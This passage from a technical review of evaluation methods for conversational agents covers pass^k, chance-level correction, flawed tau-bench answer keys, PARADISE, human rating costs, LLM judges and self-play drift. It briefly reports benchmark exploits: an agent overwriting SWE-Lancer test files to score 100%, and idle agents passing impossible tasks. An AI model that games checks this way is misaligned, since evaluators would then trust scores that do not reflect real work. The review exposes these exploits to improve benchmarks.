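where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose the agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts. There are 28 ways to choose two of the eight attempts, and in 15 of them both attempts succeeded, so pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Only one pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 27/28, or 96%. The same agent looks nearly perfect or barely adequate, depending on whether one success is enough.

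Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. In the table, the steady agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while the erratic agent solves each task 60% of the time.

| k | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 36% |
| 4 | 60% | 13% |
| 8 | 60% | 1.7% |

The steady agent is much more useful to a company, which can learn what the agent can't do and send customers who need those things to a person. GPT-4o was somewhere in between, with a retail average of 61.2% and a pass^8 of just under 25%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so there must have been a group of tasks that it solved almost every time.

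Pass^k costs more to measure because pass^8 requires at least eight runs of every task. One retail conversation cost Yao and colleagues about $0.61, including the simulated customer, so eight runs of all 115 tasks would have cost roughly $560. Their agent always chose its most likely next word, while the simulated customer's wording varied from run to run. Low pass^k scores therefore partly reflect the agent's difficulty in handling different phrasings of the same request, and handling them is a large part of a customer-service agent's job.

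### Chance level

A success rate means little until one knows what a player could get without using the conversation. In the reference game with three pictures, a pair that wins 50% of the time has done better than chance, but not by much. Suppose a pair really identifies the target in a share q of its games and guesses in the rest, and that a guess is right with probability c. Its success rate is then

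s = q + (1 − q) × c

and solving for q gives

q = (s − c) / (1 − c)

With s = 50% and c = 1/3, q is 25%. The pair used the conversation successfully in only a quarter of its games.

The correction depends on getting c right. For GuessWhat?!, the game of finding an object in a photograph, papers give a chance level of 5%. That figure assumes 20 candidate objects, which is the most a picture can have, but the average is about 8. Chance is higher than 1/8, or 12.5%, because games with few objects raise a guesser's average success rate more than games with many objects lower it. If half the pictures had 4 objects and half had 12, the average would be 8, but a guesser would win (1/4 + 1/12) / 2 = 16.7% of the time. Lee and colleagues list a baseline of 16.04%, which is about what blind guessing should achieve.

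| | Success rate | Corrected for chance of 5% | Corrected for chance of 16.04% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.04% | 11.6% | 0% |
| A questioner that learnt from human games, five questions | 46.8% | 44.0% | 36.6% |
| People | 84.4% | 83.6% | 81.4% |

Using the wrong chance level hardly changes the result for people, but it makes a player with no skill appear to have some, and it overstates the skill of weak systems most. A uniform guess is also not always the right comparison. If the targets in a set of pictures are more often people than spoons, a program that always picks a person will beat the 16% expected from uniform guessing without asking anything. The fairest chance level is the success rate of the best player that ignores the conversation.

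Evaluators can make the test stricter still by comparing a system with one that converses badly. Lee and colleagues had a program ask five questions picked at random from a human-written set, then calculate the most probable object from the answers. It won between 42% and 46% of its games, depending on how the researchers trained it to predict answers. The questioner that learnt to write its own questions won 46.8%. The two used different methods for the final guess, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that very little of the 46.8% came from asking good questions.

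### Requests the rules forbid

A definition of success should also work when a user asks for something the company's rules forbid. Lubis and colleagues, like many researchers, count an agent as successful if it fulfils the user's goal by the end of the conversation. By that definition, an agent succeeds if it grants a customer's request for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, even though the airline didn't owe the money. τ-bench avoids this problem by basing the goal state on the company's rules as well as the customer's wishes. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The rules forbid this but allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook. The customer may then simply accept the cancellation, as in Yao and colleagues' example.

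Often the agent has nothing else to offer, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues noticed that an agent can pass these tasks by returning only empty replies. They found that such impossible requests made up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The empty-reply agent's 38% on the airline tasks is higher than the 35.2% scored by the GPT-4o agent, which read the rules and talked to the customers.

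Of the 50 airline tasks, 19 are impossible, and an agent that does nothing passes them. The chance level is therefore 38%, although nobody had reported one. The overall success rate also can't distinguish agents with opposite abilities. One agent might pass all 19 impossible tasks and 6 of the others, while another passes none of the 19 and 25 of the others. Both score 50%, but the first rarely completes a booking, and the second grants every request it should refuse. Reporting the impossible tasks separately would show the difference. The checker could also require the agent to tell the customer why it refused, which an idle agent can't do.

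An agent can also pass many tasks without knowing the rules. When Yao and colleagues deleted the rules from GPT-4o's instructions, its success rate on the retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so common sense was evidently enough for most of the retail tasks it passed. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The airline score is therefore better evidence than the retail score that an agent follows a company's rules.

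### Answer keys that are wrong

In Zhu and colleagues' terms, a test has task validity if only an agent with the ability being tested can complete the task, and outcome validity if the checker marks a task as passed exactly when the agent has completed it. The idle agent reveals a failure of task validity. τ-bench has a second weakness in how it searches for required facts. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the required fact is text copied straight from the database, so an agent that sends the customer the entire database passes.

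A review of ten widely used tests of agents, most of which involve no conversation, found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. These faults can make scores too high or too low, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct for them. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of 46 web-browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed, and one agent's score in that part was 28 percentage points too low.

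The answer keys can be wrong too. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench's airline tasks lists 24 of the 50 as having known faults, including incorrect answer keys, contradictory rules and ambiguous descriptions. Some of the tasks Princeton removed for a cleaned version request actions that are impossible because they refer to past dates. When a task's key is wrong, an agent fails by behaving correctly and passes only by doing the wrong thing. The highest accuracy listed for all 50 tasks is 58.8%. Only 26 tasks, or 52%, have no known faults, so that agent must have passed some of the faulty ones, and its score doesn't show whether it acted correctly on them.

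The cleaned version has only those 26 tasks. If we treat them as a sample of all the requests an airline might get, the pass rate of an agent that passes half of them has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Two agents would need to differ by much more than that for us to be confident which was better. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing a program that solves each task automatically, to prove that a solution exists, and closely examining tasks with surprising results, such as easy ones that every agent fails.

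### An appeal to someone with no money

In *Persuasion for Good* (2019), one online worker tries to persuade another to donate to a children's charity. At the end, each privately enters a donation, up to their full payment for the task. The average donation was $0.35. A persuader may explain the charity's work clearly, answer every question and win the other person's sympathy, but still score zero because the other person needs the money for rent and donates nothing.

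Sanders, Strzalkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent*, regard such an outcome as acceptable, since nobody can expect a persuader to get money from someone who can't afford to give it. They replace the donation with an "acceptability score", which adds other qualities of the conversation, such as the listener's sentiment:

acceptability = donation + Σ Cov(donation, qualityᵢ) × qualityᵢ

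The covariance measures how strongly a quality goes with donations in the training conversations, so qualities that usually accompany donations get more weight. Suppose sentiment runs from −1 to 1 and its covariance with donations is 0.3. A warm refusal with a sentiment of 0.8 scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, while a hostile one with a sentiment of −0.8 scores −0.24.

This distinguishes a sympathetic listener from a hostile one, but not someone with no money from someone who was polite and unconvinced. The score also depends on the units used to measure each quality. More fundamentally, it measures whether the conversation resembled ones that usually raise money, rather than whether the persuader raised any. A system trained on it might learn to hold pleasant conversations that raise nothing.

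The donation is a poor score for a single conversation but a reasonable one for comparing persuaders over several hundred. *Persuasion for Good* assigned participants at random, so each persuasion strategy should have been tried on about the same share of people who can't afford to give. Their refusals lower every strategy's average about equally, so the comparison is fair. The average still can't measure skill in absolute terms, because nobody knows how much a perfect persuader would have raised.

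### PARADISE

In the 1990s, researchers at AT&T wanted a single figure for how well a spoken system performed, and chose to let users' satisfaction determine what it should reward. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, assume that users are more satisfied when the task succeeds and less satisfied when the conversation costs them more. They use the formula

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

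Here κ (kappa) measures task success, and each cᵢ measures something undesirable, such as the number of turns or repeated questions. The function N puts these measures on the same scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes seconds comparable with repetitions. Users talk to the system and fill in a satisfaction survey, and a linear regression finds the weights α and wᵢ that best predict their answers. The formula can then estimate satisfaction for new conversations without a survey.

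To calculate kappa, the evaluator lists the facts that the conversation had to establish, such as the departure city and time of a train, and compares the values the system ended up with to the correct ones. Then

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the share of values that agree and P(E) is the share that would agree by chance. This is the same correction as the one for guessing games, with agreement in place of wins. Suppose a system gets the departure time right in 85% of conversations. If there are four equally common times, P(E) is 25% and κ is 0.80. If the system only had to establish whether the caller wanted a morning or an evening train, P(E) is 50% and the same 85% gives a κ of 0.70. This correction lets evaluators compare systems that do tasks of different difficulty. *PARADISE* also gives partial credit, since a system that gets three of four facts right has a higher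 κ than one that gets none.

The weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose that over all conversations κ averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and callers hear 4 repeated questions on average with a standard deviation of 2. Agent A has a κ of 0.8 and 6 repetitions, while agent B has a κ of 0.6 and 2 repetitions. After scaling, A is at +1 on both measures and B is at −1. If the regression gives success a weight of 0.4 and repetitions a weight of 0.6, A's performance is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and B's is −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2. B scores higher, even though it fails more often, because it repeats fewer questions. If the weights were swapped, A would score higher.

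Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with hypothetical data for two train-timetable systems, in which only task success and the number of repetitions significantly predicted satisfaction. In a follow-up in 2000, they fitted such formulas to data from three real spoken systems and found that the formulas carried over well from one system to another. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, lists task completion and the speech recogniser's average score among the measures that such formulas combine, and reports that researchers still widely used the method as a baseline.

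Unlike a success rate alone, PARADISE can show which features of a system matter to users and by how much. But its weights have to be estimated from user surveys, and the same weights apply to everyone. Deriu and colleagues note that the method can't distinguish between groups of users. An expert might resent extra questions that a novice finds reassuring, and the regression would average their preferences into weights that fit neither. The formula is also linear, so it assumes that the tenth repetition annoys a caller exactly as much as the second.

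The choice of satisfaction as the target is open to dispute. Traum and colleagues gave it a smaller role in their army simulation, because a soldier who complains about unhelpful answers may have had to think harder and learnt more. They also mark a system down for checking every order repeatedly or giving the trainee few choices, even though this might help it understand the orders correctly. A regression on satisfaction would also penalise the airline agent that correctly refuses a refund. The problem is less serious for the κ part of the formula, because Walker and colleagues allow evaluators to replace κ with any measure of success that suits the task, and a database check would do.

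### How well success and satisfaction agree

Users of PARADISE's first systems could usually tell when a conversation had failed, because the system had misheard them and read out the wrong trains. Language models make fluent, polite mistakes that are harder to notice, so the link between success and satisfaction is probably weaker for them. That would fit the results of Bodhwani and colleagues, whose panel's satisfaction was almost unrelated to task success, and of ToolTurns, where a judge's quality scores ranked agents quite differently from their completion rates. But neither study measured the satisfaction of people who had used the system themselves, because the panel read transcripts of conversations with simulated customers and the ToolTurns judge was a language model.

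Older evidence is thin and mixed. Traum and colleagues scored six sessions of their simulation for how appropriate the simulated soldiers' remarks were. The three sessions from December 2003 scored 16, 83 and 93.5 in total, and the three from March scored −25, −8.5 and −18. Success rates were also generally higher in December, but the first December session, with a success rate of 17%, had a better appropriateness score than a March session with 25%. The developers had rebuilt much of the system between the two dates, so both measures may have risen for separate reasons.

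Low agreement doesn't prove that users' opinions are unreliable, because the success scores also contain errors. Suppose that tasks really succeed in 80% of the conversations that satisfy people and in 40% of those that don't, a gap of 40 percentage points. If a faulty answer key reverses a random 20% of the marks, the measured rates become 68% and 44%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points. If it reverses 40% of them, the gap shrinks to 8 points. Faulty answer keys may therefore explain some of the apparent independence of success and satisfaction, and finding out how much requires repeating the comparison on tasks whose keys have been checked.

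## What human evaluation costs and what it adds

Even with a perfect answer key, a success rate doesn't measure whether an agent was clear and tactful, whether the customer trusted it, or how much effort the conversation took. Researchers usually learn these things by asking people. Braggaar and colleagues found surveys or ratings in 81 of the 122 studies they reviewed, far more than any other method.

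### Four ways to ask people

The most direct form of human evaluation is to have someone talk to the system and then rate it. Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) did this in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* with a game called GuessWhich. A player spends nine rounds questioning a program, Alice, about a picture that only Alice can see, then clicks on pictures in a pool until they find the right one. After ten games the player rates Alice from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including fluency, consistency and how well Alice understood the questions. The player is the only one who can judge that understanding with confidence, because no one else knows what each question was meant to find out.

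Players don't remember every part of a conversation equally well, though. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had online workers mark each of a chatbot's replies during a short conversation and give an overall rating at the end. The marks for later replies predicted the overall rating better than the marks for earlier ones, so a chatbot that starts badly and recovers may get a higher overall rating than one that starts well and gets worse.

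Other studies show transcripts to people who took no part in the conversation. Several people can rate the same transcript, and new raters can return to it years later. Readers are well placed to notice a contradiction, a rude remark or an unclear explanation, but they have to guess how the user felt. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked 124 workers to read conversations in which one person recommends films to another, and to answer 18 questions from the point of view of the person looking for a film. The workers' answers about satisfaction, trust, willingness to use the system and willingness to buy were so closely correlated that they amounted to one general opinion, so a reader's rating of trust adds little to the same reader's rating of satisfaction.

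Raters can also compare two systems. In *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019), a rater sees two whole conversations side by side and picks the speaker they would rather talk to for a long time. A strict rater and a lenient one can make the same choice, even though they would give different scores out of five. Such comparisons pick up small differences in clarity and style. Li and colleagues compared four chatbots and a person discussing Wikipedia topics, and found a significant difference in eight of the ten pairings, against six with ratings. But comparisons only rank the speakers, so the winner of a pair may still be a poor conversationalist.

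Questionnaires ask several questions about each quality. The System Usability Scale, for example, has ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", each rated from 1 to 5. Asking several questions is the best way to measure trust or effort separately, because one question rarely covers either. Braggaar and colleagues note that studies often use one question anyway, and that every survey of correctness in their review did. They also cite an older finding that people's satisfaction depends more on how long a wait felt than on how long it lasted. Logged times therefore can't replace asking people how long a wait felt.

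### Which form notices a difference

Smith and colleagues tested these forms on chatbots from 2020 and 2021 that differed in known ways. They compared a large chatbot with the same model allowed to give very short replies, a much smaller model, and an equally large model not trained on conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons that the large chatbot won on preference. For the two forms that showed people only one system, the researchers drew ratings at random for each system and counted how often the large chatbot's were higher.

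| What people did | Against short replies | Against the smaller model | Against no conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Chose between two finished conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Marked each reply of one system | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rated one system at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

The researchers guess that differences in length are easy to miss unless two replies are side by side, and that a reply that makes no sense is most obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation. Three pairs of chatbots are too few to establish a rule, but the results do show that a researcher who finds no difference between two systems may have used a form of evaluation that doesn't detect it well.

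Scores for a single system also varied a lot from day to day, probably because different workers were online, so Smith and colleagues had all four chatbots rated at the same time. If one system scored 4.2 last month and another scores 4.0 today, the difference is weak evidence about which is better.

### Disagreement between raters

Raters disagree partly because some are stricter than others and partly because they notice or like different things. Müller and colleagues measured this as reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between conversations. With k raters per conversation it is

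r_k = V_c / (V_c + (V_r + V_e) / k)

where V_c is the variation between conversations, V_r the variation between strict and lenient raters, and V_e everything else. The formula makes it possible to calculate how many raters are needed for a reliability of 0.75, which researchers commonly call good.

| Quality | One rater | About five raters | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 | 7 |
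| Transparency | 0.22 | 0.60 | 11 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 22 |

Müller and colleagues paid raters £3.75 for ten transcripts, including one deliberately bad conversation to catch careless raters. At that rate, rating 200 conversations reliably would cost about £580 for satisfaction and £1,830 for humanness. So the social qualities that task outcomes reflect least are also the most expensive to measure from transcripts. The study used only conversations between people about films, so the figures could differ for conversations with a program.

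Readers disagree even about whether a task succeeded. For its study of recommender chatbots, *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) had three workers judge each of 467 conversations. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 at chance, 1 when everyone agrees), was 0.57 for overall impression, 0.48 for task completion and 0.29 for efficiency. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. Some of this disagreement is error, but some reflects real differences in taste, which would remain even if scores were averaged over more raters.

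The wording of the question matters too. Li and colleagues tried 13 wordings, ten on one pair of conversations and three on another. In each pair, one conversation was between people and the other was with a poor chatbot. All four questions about how interesting a speaker was used the same pair. When asked which speaker was "more boring to talk to", 69.6% of raters gave the more common answer. The figure was 86.7% for a longer question that made raters call one speaker interesting and the other boring. Each wording had only about 20 raters, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. Testing the wording is still a good idea, but with so few answers, the wording that scores best will partly have been lucky.

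### Bringing people and systems together

Paying people to talk to a system costs more than paying people to read about it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues paid players $5 for ten games of GuessWhich, or about $10 an hour at roughly three minutes a game. Players could also earn up to $1 for correct guesses along the way and up to $2 for the final search. Most of the pay was fixed because the AI, Alice, sometimes gave wrong answers, and the researchers thought it unfair to penalise players for them.

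The researchers kept data only from the 76.7% of workers who finished all ten games after starting. These 56 players produced 560 games, so about 73 people must have started. A study can waste less data if it plans for drop-outs. *DialFork* (2026), a test of whether conversational agents depart from the correct procedure, recruited 31 volunteers to judge conversations. One never started and four stopped early. The volunteers judged 428 of the 500 planned conversations, and the results were still balanced and usable because each volunteer worked through small sets with the same mixture of cases.

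Live conversation also needs software that ordinary surveys don't. The GuessWhich researchers had to keep a queue of workers, connect each one to a running copy of Alice and send replies quickly enough that nobody gave up. To recruit participants, *Useless but Safe?* (2026) paid $12 an hour on Prolific, a recruitment site, and accepted only people in the United States whose first language was English and who had at least 100 earlier submissions and a 99% approval rate. Each filter improves the data but shrinks the pool and makes it less like the public.

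People who play many games with Alice learn which questions it answers well, so their success partly reflects their own experience. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore let each person play only ten games, so the number of willing participants limited the size of the study.

Human partners also vary in skill. Fried, Chiu and Klein (2021), in *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue*, used a game in which two players see overlapping parts of a board of dots and have to choose the same dot. They collected 718 games, paying players $0.30 a game and another $0.15 for a win. When two people play each other, both have to be paid. An earlier team had improved its players' skill by coaching them individually with advice such as "please ask more clarification questions". Fried and colleagues decided against coaching because it is expensive and other researchers could not reproduce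 it. A success rate with human partners therefore depends on who the partners were, even when the ranking of two systems stays the same.

For the same reason, nobody can exactly rerun a study with people. Researchers can keep the transcripts and show them to new raters, and Li and colleagues reuse old transcripts to compare a new chatbot with earlier ones without anyone talking to the earlier ones again. But each person was replying to one particular system and would have said different things to a new one. The setting matters too. Deriu and colleagues describe laboratory studies in which a supervisor guided invited users through set tasks, and a field study that sent evening calls about Pittsburgh's buses to dialogue systems. The conversations in the field study were more realistic because the callers really wanted a bus, but the researchers couldn't choose the callers or their questions.

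The table lists some of these costs. *Testing the Testers* (2025), which compared companies that simulate callers to test voice assistants, also gives a recent price for having people choose between conversations.

| Study | What people did | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Played a game with the system | 560 games | $5 to $8 per ten games |
| Fried and colleagues | Played a game with the system or each other | 718 games | $0.30 to $0.45 per player per game |
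| Smith and colleagues | Talked to one chatbot and rated it | About 68 conversations per chatbot | 4.4 hours of work per chatbot |
| Smith and colleagues | Chose between two chatbots' replies | About 231 choices | 5.7 hours per pair of chatbots and question |
| Smith and colleagues | Chose between two conversations | About 324 choices | 6.0 hours per pair of chatbots and question |
| *Testing the Testers* | Chose between simulated conversations | 135 pairs, ten people each | About $2,500 |

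The few hours in the middle rows are enough to detect only large differences. The large chatbot in that study had an average preference rating of 4.19 out of 5, and the small one 3.97. With a typical spread of about one point between ratings, detecting such a gap reliably would take roughly 320 conversations per chatbot, nearly five times as many as the study had. Asking people to choose between two systems is more efficient than asking for ratings. About 190 choices are enough to detect that people prefer one system 60% of the time, and about 780 for 55%. In *Testing the Testers*, five people per pair gave nearly the same ranking as ten, so using five would have halved the cost.

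### How many games a comparison needs

Games have only two outcomes, so each one gives little information. Suppose the current version of a system wins half its games, and its developers want to know whether a new version is better. They accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If d is the difference in success rate that they want to detect, and p the success rate, each version has to play about

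n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

games. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p at one half, this is about 3.92 / d². Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of games. The last two columns assume three minutes a game, as in GuessWhich, and $12 an hour.

| Rise from 50% | Games per version | Games for both | Hours of play | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
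| To 60% | 390 | 780 | 39 | $470 |
| To 55% | 1,570 | 3,140 | 157 | $1,900 |
| To 52% | 9,800 | 19,600 | 980 | $11,800 |

The 3,140 games needed to detect a five-point rise would cost about $1,200 at the rates Fried and colleagues paid, and between $1,570 and $2,500 at GuessWhich rates. The shop errands in the study by Seshadri and colleagues took longer, about nine minutes each, so the same comparison would take about 490 hours and cost about $5,900.

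Published studies are usually much smaller. GuessWhich had 280 games for each version of Alice. With games scored as won or lost, that is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more, but the study used the number of guesses, which gives more information per game. Fried and colleagues split 718 games among three kinds of partner, which is enough to detect a difference of about 13 points. Studies of this size can miss differences between systems that matter to users.

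If a laboratory tests a hundred versions of its system in a year and wants to detect five-point improvements, the new versions need 157,000 games, which take 7,850 hours and cost $94,000. Because the pool of players changes from day to day, the old version should play alongside each new one, which doubles the cost to $188,000. If each person may play only ten games, 31,400 people must finish the study. At the GuessWhich drop-out rate, about 41,000 would have to start.

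A hundred comparisons also produce false alarms. With a 5% risk each, about two or three useless versions would look significantly better by luck, and as many would look worse. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in the whole series to 5% would take about 3,700 games per version.

### What automated play costs

In automated play, a language model takes the person's place, and the main cost is the model provider's fee. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often a whole word. In a game with nine questions and nine answers of 30 tokens each, a player might read 500 tokens of rules and all earlier messages before writing each message. The two players would then read about 13,600 tokens in total and write 540. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the game costs about 5 cents. If the models also write 500 tokens of private reasoning before each message,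 the cost rises to about 18 cents.

Actual prices vary, and images cost extra. Long tasks cost far more because the agent has to read a company's rules and search its database. At the 61 cents that Yao and colleagues paid per shop conversation, 3,140 conversations cost about $1,900, at least as much as paying people to play a short game.

Someone has to build the game and check that the scoring program works, no matter who plays. The table assumes 80 hours of building and an audit that involves reading 500 games, both at $60 an hour. Judges in *DialFork* took about 1.4 minutes per judgement, and at that rate the audit would take about 12 hours. The costs of play are for the number of games needed to detect a five-point rise, without private reasoning.

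| | One comparison, people | One comparison, programs | 100 versions, people | 100 versions, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the game | $4,800 | $4,800 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Auditing the scores | $720 | $720 | $720 | $720 |
| Playing | $1,900 | $150 | $188,000 | $7,800 |
| Total | $7,420 | $5,670 | $193,520 | $13,320 |

Automated play saves only a modest amount on one comparison, and a laboratory that needs only one might do better to pay people. For a hundred comparisons, automated play costs about a fourteenth as much as human evaluation, even without counting the software for connecting players with systems. The old version also has to play only once, as long as the partner model and the rules stay the same.

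Programs can also play the same rounds with both versions, whereas a person who has found the hidden picture can't look for it again. This reduces the number of games needed, because rounds that both versions win or both lose no longer add noise. If the two versions' results differ in only a fifth of the rounds, about 630 rounds each are enough to detect a five-point rise, instead of 1,570. All of these advantages depend on success with a program predicting success with people.

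### Language models as judges

A laboratory can also save money on raters by having a language model judge the transcripts. The model reads a conversation and a description of a quality such as tact, then scores the conversation or picks the better of two. Having the model read a 3,000-token transcript costs about a cent at the prices above, compared with 28 cents for 1.4 minutes of a person's time at $12 an hour. Unlike a check of task success, a model judge can be used when a conversation has no goal.

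Before relying on a judge, researchers have several people rate a sample of conversations without seeing the judge's answers. They then measure how well the people agree with one another and how well the judge agrees with their average or majority, correcting both for chance. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), which concerns replies to health misinformation, three doctoral students rated 100 replies. The students' agreement with one another was between 0.63 and 0.78 on Scott's pi, which has the same scale as kappa, and the judge's agreement with their average was 0.55. The judge was within half a point of the students on 87% of the replies, so it was useful but somewhat worse than another student would have been.

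Judges do best where people agree. In *RouterWorld* (2026), where most questions had a definite answer, six experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.84, and the judge agreed with their majority equally well. The same pattern appeared within one test in ToolTurns, where the judge matched people better on task success than on dialogue quality. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, a judge matched 93% of the labels on which all five people agreed when it answered a yes-or-no question, but only 63% when it used a rating scale. Tone isn't always harder to judge, however. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally sensitive conversations, the judge agreed with people most closely on empathy and respect.

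These comparisons are limited by the reliability of the human ratings. If one person's rating of satisfaction has a reliability of 0.30, even a judge that measured the true quality of every conversation perfectly would correlate with that rating at only about 0.55, the square root of 0.30. Against the average of five people's ratings, it could reach 0.83. A low correlation with a single rater is therefore weak evidence against a judge, and a very high one suggests that the judge has learnt that person's habits. Müller and colleagues recommend treating a language model as one more rater, whose ratings need averaging and checking, rather than as the truth.

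Model judges also have faults that an overall agreement figure can hide. Braggaar and colleagues describe research in which ChatGPT favoured whichever text came first, and other work in which models confused the qualities they were rating. The models' fluency scores matched human coherence scores better than human fluency scores, and longer definitions of the qualities didn't help. Swapping the order of the texts reveals the order bias, but detecting the confusion requires human ratings of several qualities.

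Raters can also agree perfectly and still miss the same mistakes. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, therefore measure a judge at Meta by its net detection rate. This is the share of real faults that it reports minus the share of faultless conversations in which it also reports one. A judge that reports faults at random scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If p is the true share of conversations with a fault, the share that the judge reports is

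reported share = false alarm rate + net detection rate × p

An improvement in the system therefore looks smaller than it is. With a net detection rate of 0.55, a real fall of five points in the fault rate appears as a fall of 2.75 points. By the formula for games, a laboratory would need about 5,200 conversations per version to detect it, instead of 1,570. When the judge is inaccurate, these extra conversations can use up much of the money saved on raters.

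Meta had used the judges for more than a year before it first audited them against carefully reviewed human labels. Their net detection rate for failures caused by the agent was −0.022, no better than chance, although tests of the individual parts had looked acceptable. After repeated audits and corrections, the rate rose to 0.550, compared with 0.611 for the process that used human reviewers. The judges did better than the human process at detecting failures caused by information the business had never supplied, scoring 0.686 against 0.553. Luo and Gao had no margins of error for these differences, and their reference labels also needed corrections.

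A person and the judges now separately assess a sample of the company's conversations. When they disagree, a more experienced reviewer sees both answers and decides. For one agent, this method was right about task completion in 82.1% of conversations, compared with 75.6% for the judges alone and 67.9% for people alone. For another, it was right in 81.7%, compared with 75.0% for either alone. People still read every conversation in the sample, so the method doesn't reduce their work there, but it helps the company estimate how far to trust the judges on the rest. The audits have to continue because a new product, a new kind of customer or a new version of the judge can change the judges' error rates.

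## Systems tested against copies of themselves

The easiest partner to set up for a dialogue system is a second copy of it, since nobody has to recruit players or build a simulated user. In this method, called self-play, the evaluator gives each copy its own role and information and counts how often the two reach the goal. Fried and colleagues tested a system on 3,000 boards this way in about an hour, while their whole study with people produced 718 games. Researchers also use the term self-play when a system plays with a program trained alongside it, such as a questioner and an answerer that learnt together.

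A copy makes the same mistakes as the system under test, so two errors can cancel out. Suppose a system always confuses left with right. In the reference game with three pictures, it describes a target with a bar on the left as having a bar on the right. Its copy takes "right" to mean left and picks the target. The pair wins, but a person who read the same description would pick the wrong picture.

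Copies of a system can share quirks without any joint training. If systems learn together, they can also adjust to each other, and their shared quirks can develop into a code that only they understand.

### Codes that only two programs share

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, had two programs invent a language. The game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. The answerer sees one object. The questioner doesn't see it, but is told which two of its properties to find out, such as colour and shape. Each program writes one symbol per turn for two turns, using symbols that have no meaning at the start, and the questioner then says what the two properties are. Both programs receive the same reward for a right answer and the same penalty for a wrong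 one, and training reinforces whatever symbols came before a reward.

The researchers trained on 80% of the objects and tested on the rest. Random guessing would get both properties right one time in 16, or about 6%.

| Symbols available | Code the programs settled on | Success on training objects | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 for each program | The answerer mostly ignores the questions and gives each object its own pairs of symbols | 100% | 25.6% |
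| 3 for the questioner, 12 for the answerer | The first question conveys the task, and the two answers have a meaning only together | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 for the questioner, 4 for the answerer, who forgets the first turn | Each question asks for one property, and each answer gives its value | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the programs used both "14" followed by "31" and "40" followed by "1" to mean a red filled triangle. No symbol in either pair meant red on its own, so the programs could not describe a new combination. In the middle version the answerer had exactly one symbol for each of the 12 possible values, but the programs still did not use them that way. They used "X" to ask for colour and "1" to answer blue only when the answerer had few symbols and no memory. All three versions scored perfectly on the training objects, so those scores alone would not have shown an evaluator the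 difference.

Even when a code is orderly, with one question symbol for each property and one answer symbol for each of its values, many different codes work equally well. There are 6 ways to assign three question symbols to three properties, and 24 ways to assign four answer symbols to the four values of each property, which makes 6 × 24³ = 82,944 codes. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, a questioner from one training run would almost never understand an answerer from another.

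### English that drifts

Most dialogue systems can write English before they are rewarded for reaching a goal, but training on that reward can make their language less like English. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained a negotiator to imitate 5,808 conversations in which people divided books, hats and balls. They then had it negotiate with a copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it won. When both copies kept learning, their messages diverged from human language, which researchers call language drift. The points depend only on the final division, so training reinforces any message that gets more points from the partner, whether or not a person would understand it.

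As a remedy, the researchers froze the partner in its original state, so that only one of the two negotiators learnt from the rewards. They also made one update from the human conversations after every four updates from rewards. The resulting negotiators could all converse with people, but they had adapted to a single partner. The table compares the negotiator that only imitated people with the strongest one, which had also trained on rewards and simulated possible continuations before each message.

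| Negotiator | Partner | Own points (of 10) | Partner's points | Conversations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Imitation model | 5.4 | 5.5 | 87.9% |
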